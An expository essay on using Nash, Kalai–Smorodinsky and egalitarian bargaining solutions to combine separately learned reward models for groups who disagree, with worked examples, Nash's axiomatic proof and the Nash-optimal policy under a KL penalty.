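# Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining solutions for learned utilities

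## From people's comparisons to a bargaining problem

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties with conflicting interests can share the gains from an agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the agreements open to the parties. Economists devised such rules for problems like trade between two states or pay talks between an employer and a union, both of which are examples in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Three of the best-known rules are the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions.

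Machine learning researchers have adopted these rules because a developer often trains one language model for people who disagree about how it should answer. One group of users may want frank answers to questions about recreational drugs, while another wants the model to discourage their use. The developer can learn each group's preferences separately, as numerical scores for possible answers, and work out which combinations of scores the model could deliver. Choosing among those combinations is a bargaining problem in which the developer computes the agreement on everyone's behalf. The obvious alternative is to choose the combination with the highest total score, and much of the debate about bargaining solutions is over whether to use that rule instead.

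### Learning a utility function from choices

People can seldom give a paragraph of text a meaningful score, but they can say which of two paragraphs they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for fitting language models to human preferences, starts from such choices. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The developer then uses many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that assigns a number to any response.

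The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it, every response i has a hidden strength pᵢ above zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between two scores. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of two points 88%, and a lead of five points more than 99%. Only differences matter. Add a constant to every score and no prediction changes, so the choices alone do not fix where a person's zero lies.

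Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They typically take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. During training, the model scores both responses in each recorded pair, and the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function above. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, in which case the correction to the model is also larger. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has judged. When all the choices come from one party, the score is that party's learned utility.

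The next step is to train the policy, the language model's rule for answering: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Training raises the probability of responses that score well. Because the reward model becomes unreliable far from the responses that annotators saw, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the best policy under this penalty in closed form. Its probability for a response y is proportional to

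π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / λ),

where π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability for y and λ is the weight on the penalty. A high score multiplies a response's original probability. If all responses score the same, the formula returns the reference policy unchanged.

### What pooling loses

All of this assumes that the data reflect one set of preferences. Standard practice is to pool the choices of many annotators and fit a single reward model to them. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) use an example with three alternatives to show what pooling can lose. Half of a population has utility 1 for A, ½ for B and 0 for C. The other half has utility 0 for A, ½ for B and 1 for C.

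Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first half prefers A to B 62% of the time and the second half 38% of the time, so the pooled rate is 50%. For A against C the rates are 73% and 27%, which also average to 50%, and B against C is like A against B. A single reward model therefore gives all three alternatives the same score. These scores don't show that B partly satisfies both halves, while A and C each leave one half with nothing. In a finite sample, noise will put one of the three slightly ahead, and Zhong and colleagues point out that it may be A or C. Fitting a separate model to each half recovers the difference. The utilities are then (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C, and both the Nash and the egalitarian rule select B.

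Keeping the two halves' utilities separate helps only if the rule for combining them is sensitive to how utility is distributed. Adding them up would still not single out B, because all three alternatives total 1. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C also gives each half ½ on average, so B is the unique compromise only if the policy must give a fixed answer. Zhong and colleagues adopt this restriction when they derive their guarantees for learned utilities.

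Pooling can even contradict a unanimous preference. Rawat treats pooled Bradley–Terry fitting as an aggregation rule that nobody has openly chosen, and describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that shows how this can happen. The theorem assumes that a candidate's score is a weighted sum of its features. Ge and colleagues construct six candidates, three originals and three near-identical copies, such that every voter prefers one particular copy to its original. The pooled fit scores that original higher, because the weights that best explain the large differences among the other candidates put this nearly identical pair in the wrong order. The theorem covers a wide class of loss functions besides the Bradley–Terry one, but it depends on the weighted-sum restriction. A reward model that could score each candidate independently would rank the unanimous pair correctly, at least if annotators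 compared every pair equally often.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to record who made each choice. They call a persistent source of preferences a party, which may be one individual or a group whose members all contribute to the same set of comparisons. Each party gets its own utility function. They leave it to someone outside the method to decide who counts as a party and how much weight each deserves. The approach also needs preferences that a utility function can represent. If a party prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such function exists, so Zhong and colleagues switch to a different procedure that works directly from the pairwise choices.

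### What a policy can deliver

Once every party has a learned utility, each policy has a value to each party. For party m it is the expected utility, averaged over the prompts that users send and over the responses that the policy might give:

Vₘ(π) = E[uₘ(x, y)], with the prompt x drawn from users' prompts and the response y from π(· | x).

With two parties, each policy can be plotted as a point, with party 1's utility on the horizontal axis and party 2's on the vertical. The points for all the policies open to the developer make up the feasible set. Nash drew the same picture for two bargainers, plotting their utilities for every agreement they could reach.

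The feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it, because policies can be mixed at random. Take one policy worth (10, 0) and another worth (0, 4). A policy that follows the first with probability p and the second otherwise is worth 10p to party 1 and 4(1 − p) to party 2. As p runs from 0 to 1, these values trace the straight line between the two points. Such mixing is nothing unusual for a language model, which already draws its answers at random from a distribution, though a lottery over contracts may seem artificial to people negotiating one. The set remains convex under a cap on the KL divergence from the reference policy, since a mixture of two policies within the cap is also within it.

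The argument assumes that a party's utility for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the prizes. This holds by construction in Nash's theory, where utilities are numbers that describe how a person chooses among lotteries, such as a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. Nash shows that the averaging rule follows if those choices meet a few consistency conditions. Annotators in RLHF compare finished responses and never lotteries, so averaging Bradley–Terry scores over a policy's random draws assumes that the scores would also predict choices among lotteries.

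For many points in the feasible set, some other feasible point would give both parties more. The Pareto frontier consists of the points at which no party can gain without another losing, and the rules differ in which of these points they select.

The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement, and a party's gain is its utility minus its utility at that point. In a swap of goods, parties who don't agree simply keep what they have. In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, own nine small items between them and have no money. With the utilities Nash assigns, his solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. For a language model, the fallback has to be chosen, and the reference policy is a natural first candidate.

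The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also needs an ideal point, which combines each party's highest possible utility, counting only outcomes that leave neither party below the disagreement point. The ideal point usually lies outside the feasible set, because the policy that is best for one party is rarely the best for the other.

### Four responses and two parties

A single prompt with four possible responses is enough to separate the rules. The letters start afresh here, and the compromise is now C.

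| Response | Utility to party 1 | Utility to party 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 |

R is what the model would answer without preference training, and (0, 0) is the disagreement point. The policy may randomise among the four responses, with no penalty for leaving R. The feasible set is then a quadrilateral with corners R, B, C and A. Its frontier slopes gently from B on the vertical axis to C, then more steeply to A on the horizontal axis. From B to C, party 1 gains 6 and party 2 loses 1. From C to A, party 1 gains another 4 and party 2 loses its remaining 3. C lies well outside the straight line from B to A, because a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B also gives party 1 a utility of 6 but gives party 2 only 1.6.

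The ideal point is (10, 4). The condition that nobody falls below the disagreement point would matter if there were a fifth response worth (20, −5). Party 1's entry in the ideal point would then rise to 11.25, the most that party 1 can get from a lottery between the new response and C that leaves party 2 at zero. It would not rise to 20, because party 2 would prefer R to the new response.

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives A, which has a total of 10, compared with 9 for C and 4 for B. Moving from C to A raises the total because party 1 gains slightly more than party 2 loses. Under A, party 2 is exactly as well off as it would have been with no preference training. This result depends on treating one unit of party 1's utility as equal to one unit of party 2's.

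The parties could vote instead. Social choice theory offers many rules for picking from a short list, and Rawat describes one that Ge and colleagues adapted to reward models, which ranks candidates by the number of rivals each defeats by majority. With two parties, every contest among A, B and C ends one vote to one. More voters might break the tie, but rankings of the three responses would still omit how much each response is worth to each party, which a choice of policy needs to take into account. Suppose C were worth (1, 0.5) instead of (6, 3). Both parties would rank A, B and C just as before, but both would now prefer a coin toss between A and B, worth (5, 2), to C. With the original C, both prefer C to the coin toss. A rule that takes only rankings of the three responses as input has to treat the two cases alike, whereas a rule for continuous sets starts from the amounts and considers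 every mixture.

The pooled reward model has a similar weakness. When annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their average win rate. As Rawat notes, this resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for position in each ranking. If we treat the utilities in the table as Bradley–Terry scores and each party supplies half the choices, A beats C 51.5% of the time, so A ranks first when annotators compare only those two. If they also compare each with B, C overtakes A even though neither party has changed its opinion of A or C, because C beats B 63% of the time and A beats B only 51% of the time.

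### Three rules for sharing the gains

The bargaining solutions apply directly to the feasible set. We write (u₁, u₂) for a feasible point, (d₁, d₂) for the disagreement point and (m₁, m₂) for the ideal point.

The Nash solution is the feasible point, among those that leave neither party below the disagreement point, with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for two-person problems that rests on a different set of axioms. Their solution is the best feasible point at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

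(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂).

The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the best feasible point at which the gains themselves are equal:

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂.

The Nash solution is C. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery between C and A that gives C most of the weight, and the egalitarian solution is a lottery between B and C. None of the three is A alone, where party 2 gains nothing. These three rules and the sum all select different policies.

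Nash welfare is a related quantity, the geometric mean of the parties' utilities. Zhong and colleagues maximise it after adding a fixed constant that keeps every value positive, and they don't use a disagreement point. The result is guaranteed to agree with the Nash solution only when each party's score is zero at the disagreement point. Zhong and colleagues note that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

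*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses a different idea, the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies in which each policy's payoff is the chance that a random person prefers its response. Nash wrote about equilibrium in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), separately from his work on bargaining. The game between policies has no parties with utilities of their own and no disagreement point, so its equilibrium is not a Nash bargaining solution.

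## The case for Nash: maximise the product of gains

Nash began with a few conditions that a fair agreement between two rational people should meet, and proved that only the feasible point with the largest product of gains meets them all. This helps a developer who must justify one policy to parties who disagree, because a party that objects to the outcome has to say which condition it rejects.

### Four conditions on an agreement

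Pareto optimality excludes a point if some other feasible point gives both parties more. Symmetry requires the parties to receive equal gains if the feasible set is symmetric, meaning that (b, a) is feasible whenever (a, b) is. Nash took this condition to express equal bargaining skill. For a developer, it means treating the parties alike unless their utilities give a reason not to.

Scale invariance requires the solution to pick the same policy after we multiply one party's utilities by a positive number. Nash did not list it among his numbered assumptions, because it follows from his theory of utility. A person's choices among lotteries determine their utility function except for its zero and its unit. If u describes the choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Nash set both parties' utilities to 0 at the disagreement point, which fixes the zero. The unit remains arbitrary,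 so a solution that changed with it would depend on something the choices don't reveal.

The remaining condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some agreements become unavailable but the solution to the original problem is still feasible, it must also be the solution to the smaller problem. The rationale is that removing options nobody was going to choose should not change the outcome.

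### Why only the product meets them

The proof shows that the four conditions force the solution to be the point in the feasible set with the largest product of gains. There is only one such point, because if two different points shared the largest product, the point halfway between them would have a larger product.

We first change units by dividing each party's gains by its gain at the product-maximising point, which moves that point to (1, 1). Because the solution is scale invariant, this doesn't change which policy it picks. In the example with four responses, the product-maximising point is C, worth (6, 3), so we divide party 1's utilities by 6 and party 2's by 3. C moves to (1, 1), A to (1.67, 0) and B to (0, 1.33), while R stays at (0, 0).

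Next, Nash shows that no feasible point lies above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, which passes through (1, 1). Suppose that one did, say (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b above zero. Convexity makes every point on the way there feasible as well. After a small fraction t of the journey the product of gains is

(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab.

When t is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the largest product available, so no such point can exist. In the example, A adds up to 1.67 and B to 1.33, both below 2. Geometers call this a supporting line because it touches the set at one place and the whole set lies on one side of it.

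A large enough square with one side along that line, centred on the diagonal u₁ = u₂, contains the whole feasible set. This square is itself a symmetric bargaining problem, so its solution must lie on the diagonal. Pareto optimality leaves only the point where the diagonal meets the line, which is (1, 1). The original feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem. Changing back to the old units turns (1, 1) into the point with the largest product.

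The product meets the four conditions. Raising both gains raises the product. On a symmetric set, the point with the largest product is unique, so it lies on the diagonal; otherwise its mirror image would have the same product. Multiplying one party's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, which doesn't change their order. A point with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains it. Nash wrote for two bargainers, but the argument extends to n parties if we replace (1, 1) with the point at which every gain is 1, and the line with the set of points whose gains sum to n.

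The most disputable step is the move from the square back to the real feasible set. The square contains agreements that the parties cannot have, yet independence carries its solution over to the real set. If response A is removed from the example, party 1's best possible outcome falls from 10 to 6, and the Nash solution is still C. With A available, party 1 accepts 6 when it might have had 10, and party 2 accepts 3 when it might have had 4. Without A, party 1 gets everything it could hope for and party 2 still gets 3. If fairness has to do with how much each side concedes, the two cases are different, but a rule that satisfies independence and chooses C in the first must also choose it in the second. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence for this kind of reason with a monotonicity condition, which the Nash solution violates.

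Nash defended independence by imagining the parties in the larger problem. If they would agree that a certain bargain is fair, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others, as long as the fair one remains available. That promise turns the larger problem into the smaller one. The argument is persuasive if the excluded bargains played no part in making the chosen one fair, but less so if C was fair partly because party 1 had given up A for it.

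A more practical defence of such a condition is that, without it, someone who can influence the figures for one option may be able to influence the choice between two others. In *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers who allocate shared resources such as grid capacity, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that divides each person's cost by the range of costs that person could face and adds up the results. Suppose two people face costs of (2, 4) under option x, (4, 2) under option y and (3, 3) under option z. Both ranges are 2, so x and y tie. If only z's costs change, to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and x beats y with a lower total, 1.33 against 1.67, although nobody's view of x or y has changed.

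A language model can produce an enormous number of responses that no annotator has judged, and the reward model is least reliable on these. A party's highest learned utility may well belong to one of them. The Nash solution depends on that response's utilities only if the response could raise the product of gains.

### Weights that cancel a change of units

The product of gains is 0 at A, 0 at B and 18 at C, and every mixture of C with A or with B has a smaller product than C. If we multiply party 2's utilities by 10, B is worth (0, 40) and C is worth (6, 30). The product at C becomes 180 and the Nash solution is still C, but the largest sum moves from A, with 10, to B, with 40. More generally, if we multiply party 2's utilities by k, the sum is largest at A when k is below 1.33, at C when k is between 1.33 and 6, and at B when k is above 6. Someone who uses the sum has to know which range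 contains the right k.

The Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum, but the weights adjust to the units. Taking logarithms turns the product of gains g₁ × g₂ into log g₁ + log g₂, which is largest at the same point. A small change in party 1's utility changes log g₁ by that amount divided by g₁, and likewise for party 2. Near the solution, maximising the product is therefore the same as maximising a weighted sum in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. At C the weights are 1/6 and 1/3, which give A a score of 1.67, B 1.33 and C 2, the same totals as in the proof. If party 2's utilities grow tenfold, its gain at C becomes 30 and its weight falls to 1/30, which cancels the change.

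A developer who sets the weights by hand has no such protection. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe an imaginary delivery company whose trained system neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, the system begins to neglect others. Fan and colleagues say a practical advantage of the Nash product is that nobody has to tune the relative scales of the rewards.

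The arbitrary unit of utility affects how people evaluate outcomes as well as how they choose them. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) illustrates this with a small game in which multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 does not change the players' equilibrium behaviour. The ratio of the best possible total payoff to the total at equilibrium still rises from 1.5 to 1.625, while the corresponding ratio of products stays at 2.25.

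The weights also guarantee each party a minimum share. In the rescaled units, where each of the n parties gains 1 at the Nash solution, the gains at any feasible point add up to at most n. If nobody falls below the disagreement point, no party can gain more than n. So the Nash solution gives each party at least 1/n of its gain at the ideal point. With two parties that is at least half, and in the example party 1 gets 60% of its maximum at C and party 2 gets 75%. With ten parties the guarantee falls to 10%.

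### The policy under a limit on divergence

When the developer caps the average KL divergence from the reference policy across prompts, the Nash solution has a simple form, close to the one Rawat gives for a single reward.

The developer maximises the sum over parties of log(Vₘ(π) − dₘ), the logarithm of each party's gain, subject to the cap on divergence. Let gₘ be party m's gain at the solution, and let λ be the rate at which the objective would rise if the developer loosened the cap slightly.

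Now shift a little probability towards response y on prompt x. Per unit of probability, the objective rises by the sum of uₘ(x, y) / gₘ over the parties, which is the weighted sum from before. The divergence rises by log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant. At the best policy no transfer of probability between two responses can help, so the quantity

Σₘ uₘ(x, y) / gₘ − λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

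must be the same for every response to that prompt. Rearranging gives a policy whose probability for y is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp((1/λ) Σₘ uₘ(x, y) / gₘ).

This is the single-reward formula with a composite reward, in which each party's learned utility is divided by that party's gain. Doubling one party's utilities also doubles its gain, so the policy stays the same.

The gains on the right-hand side depend on the policy that the formula defines. A developer can guess the gains, compute the policy, measure the gains it produces and adjust the guess until the two agree. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the four responses a 25% chance, the disagreement point remains at (0, 0), and λ is 0.1. The guessed and measured gains then agree at about 6.09 for party 1 and 2.93 for party 2. The resulting policy answers with C about 97% of the time, with A about 2.5%, and hardly ever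 with B or R. Multiplying party 2's utilities by 10 changes none of these percentages. If the developer instead maximises the plain sum with λ equal to 1, the policy answers with A 73% of the time and C 27%, but after the same multiplication it answers with B 98% of the time.

In practice the developer has to estimate the gains from samples, and errors in a small denominator have large effects.

### What survives when utilities are not comparable

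Social choice theorists also arrived at the product, but by looking for a rule that ranks all outcomes, whereas Nash asked only for the best one. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) collect results by Sen, Roberts, and d'Aspremont and Gevers that show which rankings are possible for each kind of comparison between people's utilities.

The basic requirements are Pareto, a form of continuity, and a different condition also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Here it means that the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on the parties' utilities at those two outcomes. If utilities are not comparable across people, the ranking must also stay the same when we multiply each party's utilities by its own positive number and add its own constant.

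Hall and colleagues report that when there are at least three outcomes, the only rankings that satisfy all these requirements are dictatorial, meaning they always follow one particular party's preferences. No ranking satisfies them if it must also stay the same when parties swap utilities, a condition called anonymity.

With only two outcomes, a party's utilities show which one it prefers but not how strongly. Party 1's utilities for A and C are 10 and 6. Changing the unit and the zero can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 1,000 and 0, or 6.01 and 6. The ranking of A against C can therefore depend only on which parties prefer which outcome, and a rule limited to that information falls under Arrow's impossibility theorem, the classic result about combining rankings.

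A third, fixed outcome changes this. Shilov and colleagues replace the independence condition with partial independence, under which the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on the parties' utilities at one benchmark. With R as the benchmark, party 1's gain at A is 1.67 times its gain at C, and no change of unit or zero can alter that ratio. The ranking may depend on such ratios and on nothing else. In logarithms, ratios become differences, and a continuous ranking that depends only on differences has to be a weighted sum. A weighted sum of the logarithms of gains is the logarithm of

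g₁^c₁ × g₂^c₂ × … × gₙ^cₙ,

the product of gains with an exponent for each party. Anonymity makes the exponents equal, and the result is Nash's product.

Hall and colleagues show how this works for owners of solar panels who share a power line. On sunny days they generate more than the line can carry, so the operator has to turn some of it away. Each lost unit costs owner i an amount θᵢ, which the operator cannot verify. Measured against the line accepting nothing, owner i gains θᵢxᵢ from being allowed to deliver xᵢ units. The product of the gains is therefore the product of all the θᵢ times the product of all the xᵢ. The first factor is the same for every allocation, so the operator can ignore it and maximise the second.

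Hall and colleagues' theorem assumes a benchmark that is worse for everybody than any other feasible outcome, which limits its use for language models. That assumption is natural when the benchmark is a power line that accepts nothing, but many language model policies would leave some party worse off than the reference policy does. The bargaining solution excludes those policies, whereas the theorem does not rank them.

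The result also identifies the rule to use only if utilities are not comparable, and it gives no reason to think that they aren't. Fan and colleagues place the Nash solution between maximising the total and maximising the minimum. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, object that talk of a trade-off between efficiency and fairness already assumes a common scale for measuring both. The first view fits comparable utilities, and the objection applies when they are not comparable. When units are comparable, Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, allow a family of rules indexed by an aversion to inequality, ρ. Maximising the sum corresponds to ρ = 0, maximising the Nash product to ρ = 1, and maximising the minimum to the limit as ρ grows without bound. Someone who accepts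 comparisons can still choose the product, but as one option among many.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) extends this reasoning to trained policies. Each stakeholder has a reward function with values between 0 and 1, and a policy's value to a stakeholder is the expected total reward over an episode. Mandal and Gan require a fairness measure to satisfy Pareto optimality, anonymity, continuity and a version of independence under which the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of their values to each stakeholder. If every state has at least four available actions, any measure that meets all four conditions ranks policies by the product of their values to the stakeholders.

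Ranking policies by the value of the worst-off stakeholder fails two of these conditions. It treats (0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) as equally good, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates the ratio condition, because it ranks (0.4, 0.4) above (0.2, 0.8) but reverses that order if we divide the second stakeholder's values by 4, which gives (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2). The product ranks the two policies equally before and after the division. Generalized Gini welfare, a weighted sum that gives larger weights to worse-off stakeholders, satisfies Pareto optimality but also violates the ratio condition.

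The theorem depends heavily on that condition, and a critic who thinks that utilities are comparable has no reason to accept it. The condition also makes the choice of zero on the reward scale matter, since adding a constant changes ratios. Mandal and Gan use no disagreement point, so their measure is Nash welfare rather than the Nash solution. The product also can't rank policies that give someone zero reward, since (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.9) both multiply to 0. It therefore respects Pareto optimality only among policies that give everyone a positive reward.

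### Real differences in intensity

Scale invariance prevents an arbitrary choice of unit from affecting the outcome, but it also prevents real differences in how much the parties care from affecting it. Suppose party 1 has a mild preference about tone, while a wrong answer about a medicine could endanger the people in party 2. Even if party 2's true utilities are ten times the numbers in the table, the Nash solution is still C, just as it would be if only the units had changed. Elokda and colleagues, who favour the product, concede that in many one-off problems it disregards lasting differences between people and ends up allocating resources at random.

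They have two replies. The first is that people have a reason to exaggerate if stronger reported needs earn priority. The second is that intensity still counts within each person's own utility. Elokda and colleagues imagine drivers who compete daily for the fast lanes of a highway. One driver is often late and another is rarely late, but their average urgency is the same. Maximising the product over the long run gives the second driver priority on the few days when that driver is in a hurry, because those days matter much more to that driver than other days.

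The same happens with prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and on each the model can give either party 1's favourite answer or party 2's. Party 1 values getting its favourite answer at 9 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, while party 2 values getting its own at 5 on both. A coin toss on each prompt gives the parties totals of 5 and 5, with a product of 25. The Nash solution gives party 1's answer on the first prompt, which party 1 cares about more, and party 2's on the second, for totals of 9 and 5 and a product of 45. The division would be the same if party 2 valued both at 500.

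This reply answers part of the objection. Differences in a party's intensity from prompt to prompt affect the outcome, but a party that has more at stake on every prompt gets nothing extra for it. Even if a developer has credible evidence of such a difference, the equal-weight Nash solution cannot take it into account.

### Parties of unequal size

The exponents are one way to bring in outside information. Suppose party 1 is a group of three people with identical utilities and party 2 is a single person. Treating all four as separate bargainers gives the product g₁³ × g₂, so an exponent equal to the number of members has the same effect as counting each member separately. With these exponents, splitting a group into two identical halves doesn't change the outcome, whereas with equal exponents the two halves together would count for twice as much as the original group.

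In the running example, exponents of 3 and 1 move the solution from C to a lottery with a 62.5% chance of C and a 37.5% chance of A, worth 7.5 to party 1 and 1.875 to party 2. If party 2 is the group of three instead, the solution stays at C. Because C is a sharp corner of the feasible set, it remains the solution for any ratio of exponents between 1:3 and 3:2. On a smoothly curved frontier, even a slight change in the exponents would move the solution.

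A party's guaranteed share becomes its exponent divided by the sum of all the exponents. Party 1 has three quarters of the total exponent, so it is guaranteed 75% of its largest gain of 10, and it gets exactly that. Party 2 is guaranteed 25% of its largest gain of 4 and gets nearly 47%. In the policy formula, each party's utility is multiplied by its exponent and then divided by its gain.

Unequal exponents can reflect things other than group size. Hall and colleagues mention ownership shares, and note that when partners divide a money profit, exponents proportional to their investments give everyone the same return per unit invested. Elokda and colleagues suggest giving emergency carers priority on fast lanes. Unequal exponents always give up anonymity, and Nash's theory provides no basis for choosing them. A developer who chooses between setting exponents by headcount and giving every group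 the same exponent is deciding whether people or groups should count equally.

### Who gains from risk aversion

The best-known complaint about the Nash solution is that it rewards the bargainer who is less afraid of risk. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved this in 1981 for negotiations over riskless outcomes. Rausser and Simon restate the theorem in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016): if we replace one bargainer with someone more risk-averse across all lotteries, the opponent does better. The same holds under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the complaint gives no reason to prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky over Nash.

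For example, if two parties divide $90 and both value money in proportion to its amount, each gets $45. If party 2's utility is instead the square root of its share, party 2 is as happy with $22.50 for certain as with an even chance of $90 or nothing. When party 1 gets x dollars, the product of utilities is then x√(90 − x), which is largest when x is 60, so party 1 gets $60 and party 2 gets $30. The product rises only if one party's utility grows by a larger percentage than the other's falls. Party 2 gets less because, at any given share, one more dollar raises its utility by only half the percentage it would raise party 1's.

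This result is plausible if the Nash solution is a prediction about negotiators, because a person who dreads a breakdown will settle for less. Elokda and colleagues cite Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining by alternating offers in support of the Nash solution, and the model's equilibrium does approach that solution as the bargainers become more patient. But when a developer computes the agreement, no negotiation takes place and nobody can walk out, so it is hard to see why a party should get less because it would fear a breakdown.

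However, Rausser and Simon show that the theorem depends on comparing the bargainers' risk aversion over every possible lottery. If the comparison leaves out lotteries that risk a breakdown, or something nearly as bad, a bargainer who is more risk-averse over all the others may still get better terms against every opponent. Under the Nash solution, the risk aversion that reduces a party's share is aversion to gambles over outcomes worse than the one it ends up with.

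The effect can reverse when agreements are lotteries. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that a party that might end up worse off than under disagreement needs compensation for that risk, and that a more risk-averse party needs more. A policy that draws its answers at random can create this situation. Suppose it gives party 2's favourite answer with probability p and party 1's favourite otherwise. Party 2 assigns utility 1 to its favourite, 0 to the other answer and a value q between 0 and 1 to the default. Party 1 assigns 1 to its own favourite and 0 to both the other answer and the default. The product of gains is (1 − p)(p − q), which is largest when p is halfway between q and 1. A more risk-averse party 2 values the certain default more highly relative to the gamble, so its q is higher. Raising q from 0.2 to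 0.5 raises party 2's chance of getting its favourite answer from 60% to 75%.

With learned utilities, a gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently annotators choose one response over the other. If nearly all of a party's annotators prefer a tolerable answer to the default, but they split almost evenly between the tolerable answer and an excellent one, the party's scores will rise steeply and then flatten, much like the square root in the division of $90. The party can then get less when the product is maximised, for the same arithmetical reason, even if its members are not particularly risk-averse.

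## The case for Kalai–Smorodinsky: equal fractions of what each could gain

Nash's independence condition covers what happens when options are removed, but Kalai and Smorodinsky were concerned with what happens when they are added, because the Nash solution can leave a party worse off after its options improve.

Suppose the reference policy is worth 0 to both parties, and a model can give responses worth (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). The developer then replaces this model with a more capable one, which can give all the old responses plus a new one worth (1, 0.7). The Pareto frontier is now the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), and the old solution lies just below it. The product of gains rises along that line to 0.7 at the new response, so the Nash solution moves there. Party 1's payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, while party 2's falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

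Party 2 has grounds for complaint because, whatever party 1 gets, the new model can give party 2 at least as much as the old one could. The most party 2 can get has risen from 0.75 to 0.775 when party 1 gets 0.75, and from 0.3 to 0.73 when party 1 gets 0.9.

Individual monotonicity rules out this kind of loss. If the feasible set grows and the other parties' best outcomes stay the same, the remaining party must not lose. Party 1's best outcome is 1 under both models, so the condition protects party 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies this condition, and each party's payoff rises from 0.75 to about 0.77. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives a similar pair of problems in which the second player's Nash payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.65, while both players' Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs stay at 0.7.

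A defender of the Nash solution can reply that party 2 used to get 0.75 only because it would have lost so much if party 1 had gained any more. Each extra unit for party 1 beyond the compromise took three units from party 2 under the old model, but takes only 0.3 under the new one. Now that party 2 gives up a tenth as much for each unit party 1 gains, it isn't obvious that party 2 should keep everything it had. This reply is reasonable if the outcome should depend on the rate at which the parties can trade gains, but it will not satisfy users who hear that the model has improved and find that it now serves them worse.

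### The ray to the ideal point

Nash also used the other three conditions, which are Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that with two parties only one rule meets all four. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, credits the rule to earlier work by Howard Raiffa, who in 1953 was studying how an impartial arbiter might settle such problems. A developer who computes an agreement for other people is in much the same position as Raiffa's arbiter.

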